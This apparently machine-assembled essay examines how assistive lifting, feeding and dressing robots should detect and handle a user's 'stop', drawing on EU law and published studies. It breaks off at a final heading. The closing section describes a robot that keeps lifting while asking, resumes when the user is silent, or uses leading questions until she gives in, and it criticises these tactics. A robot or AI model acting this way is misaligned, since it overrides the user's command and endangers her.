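The exclusion of medical devices affects many assistive robots, because medical status depends on what the maker intends the product for. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation counts products intended to alleviate or compensate for an injury or disability as medical devices. A feeding arm for people with paralysed hands probably qualifies, while the same arm sold as a kitchen gadget does not.

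The stopping rules still apply when a robot is a medical device. Under the same law, a medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements wherever these are more specific than the medical ones. From January 2027, these will be the requirements of the new machinery regulation, because the European Union treats references to the old Directive as references to its successor. Medical robots for rehabilitation or for compensating a disability also have their own safety standard, IEC 80601-2-78. The law of consent to treatment, not product safety law, determines whether a patient may refuse to be lifted at all.

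Patient hoists have their own standard, ISO 10535. Stopping a hoist can leave the person suspended, so a typical powered hoist has both an emergency stop that halts the boom and a separate emergency lowering device that brings the person down if the motor or battery fails. A carer can therefore stop the movement and then decide whether to lower the person. A lifting robot could offer the same two controls, provided that the lowering device still works after the stop has cut the motor power.

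### The AI Act's "stop" button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". For a robot that lifts people, this is more suitable than a requirement simply to halt. However, the Article gives this power to the person assigned to oversee the system. In a care home that may be a nurse, in which case the person being lifted would depend on other rules for the power to stop the robot.

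As adopted in 2024, the Act treated AI as high-risk when it served as a safety component of a machine or a medical device that needed an outside body's assessment. An ordinary speech interface on a robot with separate safety controls might therefore fall outside Article 14. The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the Act has changed, the 2024 wording is a better guide to what Article 14 requires than to which machines it will cover.

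### Does a spoken "stop" count as an emergency stop?

A spoken "stop" does not by itself count as an emergency stop under EU law or ISO's standard. Both the Directive and the Regulation require an emergency stop device to be clearly visible and quickly accessible, and to stay engaged until someone releases it. A spoken word is invisible and lasts about half a second, so it can't meet these requirements as a latching button can. A robot that takes voice commands therefore still needs a physical emergency stop, unless one of the exemptions applies.

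Neither law forbids a maker from adding voice as an extra way to stop the robot. If the speech recogniser performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the European Union puts it in the category with the strictest conformity assessment, which involves an outside body. It is unclear whether this covers a recogniser that learned from recordings and no longer changes. A maker might avoid the question by treating voice as a convenience and relying on the button for safety.

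Even so, a spoken "stop" would still be legally relevant. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given "the stop command", and the rule does not specify how the command must be given. On the most natural reading, a robot that accepts spoken orders and has recognised "stop" has received a stop command. A maker could reply that the rule refers only to official stop controls. But makers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, which includes unintended uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It is easy to predict that a frightened person will shout "stop" at a robot that has been taking spoken orders.

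### Does any rule let a robot decline a stop?

The general requirements of the Directive and the Regulation contain no rule that lets a machine refuse a stop command. The closest provisions concern how it stops, allowing it to make a safeguard movement, keep its motors on, or shut down in a particular order if safety requires that order.

A maker might seek an exception in the Directive's general principles, under which a design must come as close as possible to any objective that the state of the art may not allow it to meet. This could excuse an exoskeleton that takes one more step before it stands still, but hardly one that keeps walking across the room, because a design that stops after one step is clearly possible.

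Another possible reason to delay a stop is the rule that a control that performs several actions must display the chosen action clearly and, "where necessary", ask for confirmation. A microphone that accepts many commands arguably fits this description, so a manufacturer could argue that the robot must ask "Do you really want me to stop?" before stopping. But an unnecessary stop usually does little harm and the delay could injure someone, so the robot can stop moving first and ask afterwards.

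A stop control must also work regardless of its user's rank. If a machine has several control positions, using one must normally lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. A nurse who takes control of the robot at the main panel therefore cannot disable a stop button on the resident's armrest by doing so.

The law requires the maker to prevent any moment at which every way of stopping is worse than carrying on, so it has no provision for such moments. If a lifting robot cannot hold or lower a person at some point in the lift, the maker must change the mechanism or the movement, and may not instead program the robot to ignore "stop" at that point.

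The general rules are less clear about whether the person in the robot's arms must have a stop control. They require one at each workstation, and an armchair may not count as a workstation. The Directive also has an additional chapter on lifting people. As a general rule, it requires that people on the part of a machine that supports them be able to control its movement themselves, and that, unless the part is fully enclosed, it move only while they keep operating the control. If a robot's arms count as such a part, the woman could stop the lift by letting go of a button, without having to speak.

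## How does a robot recognise and interpret "stop"?

The legal duty to stop begins once someone has given the stop command, so a robot that takes spoken orders has to work out whether it has received one. A user can say "stop" to halt the robot's arm, to tell it where to put a mug or to end a meal. She can also say it to her dog rather than to the robot, and she may not say it if she is in pain.

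### What people mean by the word

*Making Sense of Stop* (2021), an anonymised conference submission, examines the word "stop" in SCOUT, a collection of conversations between people and a robot. Each participant directed a small wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building, following its progress only on a map and in photographs they asked it to take. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but one experimenter interpreted their instructions and another drove it with a joystick. The researchers classified 132 uses of "stop" from 208 twenty-minute trials.

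| When the participant said "stop" | Uses | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 38 | To name a stopping place ("stop at wall") or separate two steps |
| While settling the details | 9 | To supply a missing end point ("until I tell you to stop") |
| While the robot was carrying out the instruction | 71 | To halt it now |
| After the robot had finished | 14 | To confirm that it was done |

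Only the 71 uses during a movement, just over half of the total, called for an immediate halt. In 59, the participant apparently just wanted the robot to halt, sometimes because something new had appeared on the map. In the other 12, the participant went on to correct or replace the instruction. The researchers call their counts rough because they had to infer the meaning from the surrounding conversation. A robot has less information than they did, because it has to react before it knows what the user will say next.

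If the man at the table says "stop at the table" and the soup robot halts in the middle of the kitchen, he only has to repeat himself. Ignoring a command to stop immediately is a more serious mistake. *Making Sense of Stop* suggests that a robot can probably ignore the word if it has just finished the movement. This is reasonable for a robot exploring an empty building, but an assistive robot that has finished moving may still be pressing on someone's arm.

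"Stop" can also forbid a habit, as in "stop filling the spoon so full". The robot can halt without first working out whether the user means this or wants to pause or end the task, because the difference only affects what it does afterwards.

"Keep going until I say stop" is riskier because where the movement ends depends on how fast the robot reacts. *ScoutBot* (2018), which describes a similar set-up, rules out such instructions because a slow, unreliable link could let the robot go too far. A robot lifting at 10 centimetres per second that takes half a second to react would overshoot by at least five centimetres.

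### "Stop" said to someone else, "wait" and cries of pain

Xiao and Cossovich (2026) point out in *VoiceGuard* that the microphone on a wheelchair-mounted arm picks up carers' speech as easily as the user's. The robot may therefore hear a "stop" that a carer says to a child. Language models can often tell whom a remark is for, but some of their mistakes would matter here. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) gave three models invented conversations between two people and an AI agent. When it was clear whom a remark was for, two of the models judged correctly about 99 percent of the time. The third responded to 61.9 percent of the remarks that were clearly for the other person.

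The two better models had trouble with ambiguous remarks when the speaker was facing the wrong way. When told where the speaker was looking, they followed that direction in 85 to 94 percent of the misleading cases. The models were small and worked on written dialogue, so the rates may not hold for a care robot. But a woman halfway out of her chair may well look at her carer when she says "stop", and a robot that relied on her gaze would assume she was speaking to the carer and keep lifting.

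It is safer for the robot to halt first and work out afterwards whom the speaker meant. If the carer was talking to the child, the user has lost a second or two. People can also prevent some of these mistakes. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses conversations in which people standing near a robot shaped their asides to each other so that it would not respond.

"Wait" usually asks for a pause, though it can also open a question, as in "wait, is that soup?" In either case the robot can first hold still, as it would for "stop". Tone can then help it decide what to do next. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) describes a task in which a robot lifts a bottle and must keep it if the user says "Yes!" but switch to another if the user says "Yes?" A plain transcript would lose this difference, as well as the one between "stop!" and "stop?"

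A cry of pain is harder to interpret. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* reviews earlier studies, one of which found a strong link between calling out and pain, while another found only a weak or medium one. Quietness also had a weak or medium link to pain, so a silent user may be in pain too. In *Reducing Barriers for Best Practice in People Living with Dementia*, clinicians in Brazil and the Netherlands agreed that groaning is specific to pain, but the Brazilian clinicians disagreed among themselves about shouting. *Do we assess all relevant behaviours in children with cognitive impairments* cites evidence that sounds alone are a limited sign of pain and are more reliable when combined with other signs.

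When a person groans during a lift, the robot only has to determine whether to keep lifting. It can hold still on much weaker evidence than a clinician needs to diagnose pain and choose treatment.

### A robot that sorts interruptions

A talking robot faces a similar problem when someone speaks over it. Cao, Moon and colleagues, in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, built a system that sorts interruptions into four types, based on 246 interruptions in YouTube videos of discussions, talk shows and press briefings:

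- **Agreement**, such as "yeah" or "okay". The robot keeps talking.
- **Assistance**, such as offering an idea that the speaker may need. The robot thanks the person or says "yes", and goes on.
- **Clarification**, such as "What percent?" The robot answers and then goes on.
- **Disruption**, such as disagreeing or changing the subject. The robot normally falls silent and responds.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, does the sorting. The robot's name and the word "stop" bypass the model, and the robot falls silent as soon as the system detects either.

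The researchers tested the system with 21 people aged 18 to 30. In one task, each participant had five minutes to choose equipment for surviving in a desert. In the other, they prepared a short speech on capital punishment. To provoke interruptions, the robot argued with them and sometimes talked for about a minute without a break. Participants interrupted it 121 times. The researchers excluded ten of these interruptions, five because of an apparent network fault and five because they set off scripted events.

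The robot handled 104 of the remaining 111 interruptions successfully, or 94 percent. The language model correctly classified 44 of the 55 interruptions that reached it, or 80 percent. Participants used a trigger word in 47 interruptions, and the speech recogniser missed it in four of them.

The researchers estimate that a robot that always fell silent would have handled 85 percent of interruptions successfully. Its only failures would have been 17 needless pauses when someone agreed with it or tried to help. The robot that sorted interruptions avoided most of these pauses, but four times it kept talking when the participant wanted it to stop.

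### From talking to lifting

For a lifting robot, missing a stop is much worse than stopping needlessly. Suppose that a needless stop carries a penalty of 1 and a missed stop a penalty of 50. Always stopping would then have given a total of 17 in this study. The sorting robot's total would have been 202, with 200 from its four missed interruptions and 2 from its two needless silences. A system with a better success rate can therefore be more dangerous, although the comparison is rough because someone who interrupts a speech is not necessarily asking for an emergency halt.

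Two of the system's rules would also be unsafe for a robot lifting a person. The first is that the robot finishes speaking if it has less than two seconds of speech left. A lifting robot with this rule could raise the woman another 20 centimetres after she said "no". The second is that if someone disrupts the robot within five seconds of its starting to speak, it may insist on its turn and summarise the rest before giving way. That is tolerable in a debate, but a robot that finished a shortened version of the lift after a protest would be overriding the user.

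The trigger words carry over better because they don't depend on the language model's judgement. In the four cases where the robot kept talking, the participants tried again, and the second attempt always worked. But some participants felt it was rude to say the robot's name or "stop", so a care robot should also respond to politer phrases such as "hang on a moment".

Timing also matters more in physical tasks. A conversational system usually waits for the end of a sentence, but "stop, you're hurting my shoulder" takes about two seconds to say, and the robot should react to the first word. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that a stop command may have to interrupt a movement before the robot has completed it. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that many robots cannot do this because they finish their current step before they process a new instruction. Their humanoid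 runs two copies of the same model. While one moves the robot, the other listens and can halt it.

The word that ends a stop should also be chosen carefully. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) halts at the word "stop" and stays halted until the user says "okay". It detected both words in every trial, though only three people took part. In a care home, "okay" would be a poor choice because a carer who says "okay, I'm coming" could end the stop by accident.

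### Users who cannot speak clearly or reach a button

Many people who need an assistive robot have dysarthria, a disorder of the speech muscles that makes their speech slurred or slow. It affects up to 78 percent of children with cerebral palsy, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026), and can reduce speech recognition accuracy to 50 or 60 percent. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites studies in which recognisers often got more than 30 percent of words wrong when the impairment was moderate and more than 60 percent when it was severe.

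Short commands are easier to recognise. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), the word error rate was about 8 percent for commands to a digital assistant and 19 percent for spontaneous speech. The rate of missed stops is a different measure, because it depends on a single word and on how the person says it when frightened. Repeated attempts are also not independent, because someone whose "stop" sounds like "dop" will probably say "dop" again. A robot that missed 8 percent of stops would therefore miss two in a row more often than the 0.6 percent expected if attempts were independent.

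A robot can partly compensate for transcription errors by accepting words close to the command. One method counts how many letters separate the transcript from the command. "Top" is one letter away from "stop", so the robot could halt for it. But "step" is also one letter away, and a carer may well say "step" while helping someone to stand. The robot would probably halt by mistake less often if it learned how a particular user says "stop".

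A stop button solves the speech problem only for people who can press it. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports a study in which eight people with motor impairments directed a feeding robot through a tablet while an experimenter held the run-stop button. This was a sensible precaution for a trial, but at home it would leave the user dependent on someone else noticing the problem in time.

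### Gestures, tensing and turning away

An open palm facing outwards is an obvious gesture for "stop", and *Enabling Intuitive Human-Robot Teaming Using Augmented Reality and Gesture Control* (2019) uses it to halt a mobile robot. According to *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025), a review, robots recognise still poses like this one more reliably than moving gestures, but people avoid gestures that make them feel conspicuous. The gesture also does not work for someone who cannot raise a hand or has one arm in a sleeve.

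A person may also signal "stop" without a deliberate gesture, by turning away from the spoon when full or stiffening as a sleeve goes over a sore shoulder. A dressing robot could detect the stiffening as extra force on the garment, although a snagged cuff may produce a similar force. The clinicians in *Reducing Barriers for Best Practice in People Living with Dementia* agreed that guarding a part of the body is specific to pain, but the Dutch nurses and physicians disagreed about freezing.

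*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) compares two feeding systems that respond to the user's behaviour. WAFFLE uses sensors in glasses to detect head movements, chewing and speech, and pauses the robot while the user is busy. CRAFTT tracks the user's face, head and gaze on video and adjusts how fast the spoon approaches and how close it comes.

Most participants who commented on the subject felt in control. One WAFFLE user with a motor impairment said the robot "stopped when I wanted to". But another participant said WAFFLE sometimes failed to notice chewing, and some felt they had to keep unnaturally still. A few preferred to open their mouths as a deliberate signal for the next bite. Only two of the 43 participants across both studies had motor impairments, so the results may not hold for people with tremors or involuntary movements.

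Feeling in control is also different from being able to stop the robot. A CRAFTT participant felt able to stop it with facial reactions, but the system was designed to adjust speed and distance, and nobody should rely on it in an emergency. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers may combine such signals with an explicit safety override, a control that lets the user overrule the robot.

The meaning of a signal also depends on the task. In seven cases, Cao and colleagues saw participants silently signal that they wanted to interrupt, for instance by opening their mouths. During robot-assisted feeding, an open mouth could mean that the user wants the next spoonful.

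### Different stopping points

People in the same room can disagree about when a robot should stop. In *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly et al., 2025), professional dancers, some of them disabled, improvised with robot arms in five three-day workshops while colleagues stood by with emergency stop buttons. In one session, an arm brushed the back of a dancer crouching beneath it. The colleague with the button tensed her shoulders and nearly pressed it, but trusted the dancer's skill. The dancer later described the improvisation as one of the nicest moments with the robot.

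In another session, someone replayed a recorded movement on the wrong robot while a dancer was resting on cushions nearby with their prostheses off. The dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the colleague with the button, and the person at the controls made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody said "stop". About nine seconds after the dancer's arms moved, the robot came close to the dancer's thigh and the colleague pressed the button. Afterwards, one participant said that three people in the room would necessarily have "different stopping points".

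Benford and colleagues suggest that robots might learn to recognise such silent cues. The resting dancer's movement would have given a robot several seconds' warning. But a robot that reacted to any tension in the room would have ended the earlier dance because a spectator was nervous, even though the person taking the risk wanted to go on. This is a reason for an assistive robot to give the user's signals more weight than a bystander's unease, though a bystander may see a danger that the user cannot. The evidence comes from a few episodes with skilled performers, so it shows that stopping points can differ but not how often they do.

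The dancers also disliked it when the arms suddenly froze at their built-in limits. Benford and colleagues recommend "soft boundaries", such as increasing resistance, that let a person feel the limit coming. A care robot could use the same idea in reverse by easing off when the user begins to tense.

### How sure must the robot be?

Since all these signals are uncertain, the robot has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants it to stop, Cf the cost of a needless halt and Cm the cost of missing a stop, over and above the cost of halting correctly. If the robot halts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × Cf. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × Cm. Halting is better when

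p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

With Cf = 1 and Cm = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Raising Cf to 20 raises the threshold to 20/70, or about 29 percent.

This strongly affects which signals count. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that the woman wants the lift to stop in any given second, and she makes a muffled sound that is ten times as likely if she wants to stop as if she does not. The probability that she wants to stop then rises to about 4.8 percent. In this invented example, a missed stop always carries a penalty of 50.

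| First response | Cost if needless | Threshold | How many times likelier the sound must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or hold | 1 | 2% | 4 |
| Lower her into the chair | 5 | 9% | 20 |
| Cut the power | 20 | 29% | 80 |

A robot that can slow down or hold its position will respond to the muffled sound, while one that can stop only by cutting the power will ignore it and go on lifting, even with the same microphone and the same estimate of what she wants. Making the first response less disruptive can therefore help a user with slurred speech as much as a better recogniser would.

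A minor response, such as a pause, also gives the robot time to gather more evidence before it does anything more disruptive. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that pauses when the user reports pain and then continues more slowly. If the user is still uncomfortable at the lowest speed, it ends the task. Pausing is a good first response to an uncertain signal, but the robot must then decide whether to continue, ask or give up. A user who has clearly said "stop" should not have to complain several times.

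A 2 percent threshold allows many false alarms. Of the halts triggered right at the threshold, about 49 in 50 would be needless. If the robot pauses at every cough, the meal goes cold and the carer may switch the detector off, which would leave the user worse off than having a less sensitive detector. Cf should therefore include annoyance and the burden of repeated interruptions. But the best remedy is usually to make the pause shorter and gentler, so that the user hardly notices a false alarm.

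Raising the threshold in risky phases would be a mistake, even though the formula seems to imply it. When the woman is off the seat but not yet on her feet, a badly chosen stop could drop her, so Cf is high and the robot would need clearer evidence before stopping. Her voice may also be at its weakest then, because she is straining or frightened. The robot would therefore ignore a murmur when she depended completely on the robot, although it would have responded to the same murmur while she was safely seated.

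Missing a stop can also do more harm in these phases. If Cf rises from 1 to 20 while Cm rises from 50 to 1,000, the threshold stays at 2 percent. Designers can avoid the problem by ensuring the robot can slow down or hold at every point in the lift, so that a murmur is always enough to interrupt it.

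## When should a robot ask whether to finish first?

A robot that can hold still at every point in a lift has time to find out what the user meant by "stop". Once she is off the seat, with the robot's arms stopped behind her back, she cannot stay there for long. She may want to sit down again, or to catch her breath and carry on. The robot could ask her, but asking takes several seconds, and what it does during that time may matter more than her answer.

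### Four responses

After recognising "stop", a robot can halt and then ask whether to finish, ask while it keeps moving, move to the nearest safe state and halt there, or finish the task and report. Each response suits only some of the reasons a user might say "stop".

Halting first suits nearly every reason the woman might have for telling the robot to stop. She may be in pain, frightened, dizzy or having second thoughts, and the robot doesn't have to guess which. Halting goes wrong only if keeping still hurts her.

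Asking while still moving makes sense if the user's reason for saying "stop" can wait a few seconds. It can wait if she was talking to the dog, but not if the arm is bruising her ribs.

A robot that lowers a user back into her chair without asking assumes that she is better off there. That is reasonable if she feels faint, but not if her shoulder is caught between the robot's arm and the chair. If she only wanted a short rest, she will have to repeat the first half of the lift.

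Finishing and reporting afterwards is right only if she had no real reason to speak, or if her reason matters less than getting her upright. The robot rarely knows whether either is true. Unless standing is the nearest safe state, finishing overrides her, even if the robot reports it politely afterwards.

### The half-raised woman in numbers

The numbers in this model are invented. When the woman says "stop", there is a 0.3 chance that the movement is hurting her, and if so, it does 5 units of harm a second. A question and its answer take 3 seconds, so if the robot keeps lifting during the exchange, the expected harm is 0.3 × 5 × 3 = 4.5. A powered hold has an expected harm of 1, from the jolt and the awkward posture. Cutting the power has an expected harm of 20, because she would probably fall. Lowering her takes 2 seconds and is as likely to hurt as raising her, so its expected harm is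 0.3 × 5 × 2 = 3. Finishing the lift takes 4 seconds, so its expected harm is 0.3 × 5 × 4 = 6.

Holding and then asking is the least burdensome option. Asking while moving would be better only if the chance of pain were below 1/15, or about 7 percent, or if the exchange took less than two-thirds of a second, which is barely enough time to ask a two-word question.

The comparison makes holding look slightly better than it is, because she still has to go up or down afterwards, and that movement may hurt too. If the robot learned nothing from her answer and then lowered her, the total harm would be 1 + 3 = 4, compared with 3 for lowering her immediately. Holding is better only if her answer brings the expected harm of the next movement below 2. It probably would. If she says "my shoulder", the robot can shift its arm before it moves her, and if she says she was out of breath, the movement wasn't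 hurting her. The robot has a reason to ask only if her answer could change what it does next.

### When holding hurts or is impossible

Now suppose her knees are bad, so every second in a half-squat is certain to do 2 units of harm. The total for a 3-second hold is then 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. In another case, she is walking in an exoskeleton and says "stop" with one foot in the air. The frame can't hold her in that position, but it can put the foot down in 0.6 seconds, for a total of 0.3 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Reaching the far side of the room would take 10 seconds.

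| Response | Holding is tolerable | Holding hurts | Mid-step, no hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in a powered hold, then ask | **1** | 7 | Impossible |
| Ask while moving on | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Move to the nearest safe state, then ask | 3 | **3** | **0.9** |
| Finish, then report | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Cut the power | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When holding is bad, the best response is to move to the nearest safe state and ask there. Asking while continuing the task is not the best option in any column. As the robot lowers her, it should tell her what it is doing ("putting you down") rather than ask, and listen for another "stop".

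To use the second column, the robot needs information that the hold hurts. This might come from a carer who sets it up, or from sensors that detect her weight sagging onto its arms. Dressing has a milder version of the same problem. In the study sessions that preceded *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), most participants' arms were tired by the end, and later participants were only 21 to 39 years old. An older user who says "stop" with her arm stretched out may mainly want to lower it.

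Some machines already reverse a movement without asking the user. *A Reactive Robotized Interface for Lower Limb Rehabilitation* (2015) describes a device whose moving handles guide a patient from sitting to standing. When it detects that the patient is abandoning the movement, it switches to "Return" mode and moves the handles back to where they started along a set path. The patient doesn't have to say anything, which helps someone who is short of breath. However, if a patient pauses to find her balance, the device might treat the pause as abandoning the movement and start to lower her.

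An exoskeleton has little reason to ask whether to finish a step when its wearer tells it to stop, because the foot has to land first, as it does for the humanoids that Ding and colleagues describe. *A novel gesture interaction control method for rehabilitation lower extremity exoskeleton* (2025) describes an exoskeleton with a hand gesture that stops walking at any point by drawing the legs back to a standing position. A separate emergency button ends movement immediately. The gesture is better in mid-step, while the button is for discomfort that cannot wait for the legs to come together.

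### Marking the stopping points in advance

A robot has no time to compare all the consequences of stopping and finishing when someone shouts, so its designer has to do much of this beforehand. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, gave each skill of a household robot one of three labels. The robot may interrupt an "immediate" skill, such as putting a block in a basket, at any time. It may interrupt a "safe point" skill only at certain stages, for example after it has released the cube it is stacking. It has to finish an "uninterruptible" skill before stopping.

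They tested the labels on a Unitree G1 humanoid that worked at two tables. In 125 trials, a new instruction arrived at different points in an ongoing task, and the robot interrupted itself at the correct moment every time. The best of three rival planning methods averaged 51.6 percent. But the correct moment was defined as the one the label prescribed, and the rival methods did not use the labels. The trials show that a robot can follow such labels reliably, but they did not test whether the labels are right. None of the new instructions was a plain "stop" from a person in the robot's arms.

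The two skills labelled uninterruptible show how such a label can go wrong. One was hanging a roll of tape on a peg. The other was putting a ball into a can held in the robot's other hand, which got the label because letting go would drop the can or the ball. That is a reason to keep the gripper closed, but the robot could presumably have stood still with the can in its hand. If a designer labelled lifting a person uninterruptible for the same reason, the robot would finish every lift even if the user told it to stop, although the risk of dropping the person only rules out letting go.

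The labels also concern objects, since Zhang and colleagues count a skill as immediate if halting it never leaves an object in a hazardous state. For a care robot, the test would have to include the person. A robot can safely stop stacking cubes once it has put the current one down, but stopping with a jacket sleeve at someone's elbow may hurt their arm even if the jacket is undamaged.

### The dressing trials

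The jacket case has the most direct evidence, but there is little of it. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* reports trials with two healthy participants from the research group. Each sat beside a robot arm that pulled a sleeve over the left hand and up to the shoulder. They communicated with the robot by text through a chatbot.

The researchers measured forces in 28 trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who imitated the stiff arm postures common after a stroke. They used these measurements to class forces up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag, and anything above 35 newtons (about the weight of 3.5 kilograms) as hazardous. They then deliberately snagged the fabric or had the participant report pain under four conditions.

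| Condition | Trials | What the robot did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snag, with the user's help | 12 | Paused above 35 N and asked the user to free the garment or abort | Users resolved 25 of 31 severe snags and aborted over the other 6 |
| Snag, robot alone | 9 | Paused, backed off and tried another path, for up to 40 seconds | The robot resolved 20 of 23 severe snags and gave up on 3 |
| Reported pain | 3 | Paused, offered to be gentler or abort, and aborted if the slowest speed still hurt | One dressing completed, two aborted at the elbow |
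| No strategy | 3 | Kept pulling | The user pressed the emergency stop each time, after forces of 41 to 60 N |

The robot always halted before it asked. In the first snag in the published log, it paused within five milliseconds of the force passing 35 newtons, asked 0.4 seconds later and resumed after another five seconds. But it had already pulled for 7.6 seconds while the force climbed from 15 to 35 newtons. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy*, which ran 22 trials with each of 12 participants, ended a trial once the force passed 18 newtons or the participant asked to stop. With a similar limit, the robot in the log would probably have asked several seconds sooner.

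The robot did not ask a question when the user plainly told it to stop. The chatbot classed "Stop the dressing" as a request to abort. If the user asked for a pause, the robot halted and replied, "I have paused the dressing. Let me know when I should resume." This is a good response for a person sitting in a chair with a sleeve half on. She can wait, so the robot can wait too, without asking her to justify the request.

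*Hybrid Control Strategies* concludes that robots can clear minor snags alone but need the user for complex ones. The success rates don't show this, since the robot alone resolved 87 percent of severe snags and users resolved 81 percent, in average times of 7.4 and 7.0 seconds. The number of attempts is better evidence, because the robot needed only 21 attempts for the 20 snags it cleared but made 14 more on the three it could not clear. If the first attempt fails, the robot should probably ask. Three snags are weak evidence for this rule, but following it has little downside.

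One of the robot's aborts might have been a good time to ask the user whether to finish first. According to the log, the robot had just freed the sleeve after 40.8 seconds, but the limit was 40 seconds, so it opened its gripper and withdrew. Many users would have wanted it to carry on.

The pain trials have a different weakness, which is that the chatbot responded to complaints such as "too tight" and "slow down" with the same offer to be gentler, meaning slower. Slowing down does not loosen a tight sleeve. In both aborted trials, the user reported pain at the elbow and accepted two reductions in speed, but the sleeve was left where it was. Asking what was wrong might have led to a better remedy, such as pulling from another angle.

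The trials had two participants, who both knew the project, so they cannot show how a frail or frightened user would respond. They also did not compare asking with simply halting, which is the most important comparison here. In the condition without a strategy, the robot did neither, so its poor results there do not show whether asking is better.

### Wording the question

The robot's questions about the snag and about pain were each 24 words long. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, each would take nearly ten seconds. Someone in a half-squat needs a shorter question, such as "I can't hold this long. Sit down, or carry on?" This takes about four seconds and includes the consequence of waiting and both choices. Because the robot is already holding her, the extra second or two matters much less than it would if she were still moving.

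The two options should have distinct names. If the robot asks a yes-or-no question such as "Shall I continue?", a carer's stray "okay" could restart the lift. "Up" is also a poor name for an option, because a slurred "stop" can sound like it, and the robot would then resume the lift when the user was trying to end it.

The robot also needs a default in case she doesn't answer. She may have fainted, or the microphone may have failed, so silence should never count as permission to carry on. Suppose each second of silence adds another 0.2 units to the penalty for holding her. After ten seconds that penalty reaches 3 units, the same as for lowering her, and by then the robot should have started to lower her. A carer can explain this default before the lift so that the robot doesn't have to explain it partway through.

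The robot should ask only once whether to finish. If she says "stop" again, it should treat finishing as ruled out. She still can't stay where she is, so the robot should tell her it is putting her down and lower her slowly, halting again if she objects to being lowered. If she can bear neither being held nor being lowered, the robot needs to call a person.

A robot's questions can disrupt the user even when nobody is in pain. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were slower, more anxious and more prone to error when a computer system interrupted them in the middle of a task than when it interrupted them at a natural break. The finding may not fully apply to a user who has just said "stop", because she interrupted the task herself. But it is still a reason to save any question that can wait,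 such as whether she wants the jacket at all, until she is sitting comfortably.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculated when a simulated robot that has just failed to pick something up should ask a person for help instead of acting on its own diagnosis. Each repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and each question carries a penalty of 3. The person answers correctly 80 percent of the time, unhelpfully 15 percent and wrongly 5 percent. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59 percent chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is only 1, the threshold rises to 82 percent, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

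They then gave this choice to six open vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. None adjusted how often it asked to match the penalty for asking. Three asked every time or nearly every time, even when the penalty was 10, and one asked in fewer than 30 percent of cases even when it was 1. The models' stated confidence was no guide either. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, and the same advice would suit a lifting robot. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

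They also found that a person isn't always the best source of information. A classifier that used the robot's force readings identified the cause of a failed grasp 99 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the best classifier that used camera images. If a lifting robot detects its arm pressing unusually hard on one side, it has a clue about what is wrong. It can ask "Is it your left shoulder?" or, better, ease off on that side while she answers.

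Accuracy also fell when the simulated person described what had happened in ordinary language instead of repeating one of the listed options, from 79 to 54 percent for one model and from 77 to 48 percent for another. A user in pain won't word her answer to match a list. If she says "it's digging in", the robot should at least understand that she isn't telling it to carry on.

### When the question is a way of not obeying

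A robot that asks "Shall I just finish?" while it is still lifting turns the woman's command to stop into a request, even though the question sounds considerate. By the time she answers, three of the remaining four seconds have passed, so she has had to argue for a stop she had already ordered, and most of the remaining lift is done. The robot does the same if it halts but resumes when she is silent, or asks again until she gives in. In each case it finishes the task unless she keeps resisting.

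Wording can have a similar effect without any movement. "We're nearly there, shall I just finish?" recommends an answer and leaves out the alternative. Pathak and Krishna found a related pattern in the two models whose questions they analysed. Neither model ever asked "what went wrong?", and nearly all their questions about objects the robot couldn't find sought to confirm a suspected cause, usually one the model already favoured. A robot that has just been lifting someone could easily ask leading questions in the same way, since its plan is to finish lifting.

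Still, some people who say "stop" do want to finish once they have caught their breath, and a robot that never offered would make them start again. The offer is harmless if the robot has already halted, names the alternative and accepts silence as a no. An inspector could check this from the robot's records by measuring how far it moved between "stop" and the answer, and how often it went on to complete the task. A high completion rate would not prove that the robot pressured anyone, but if the rate fell sharply when the robot mentioned sitting down first, the wording probably influenced some of the answers.

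### Picking the task up again

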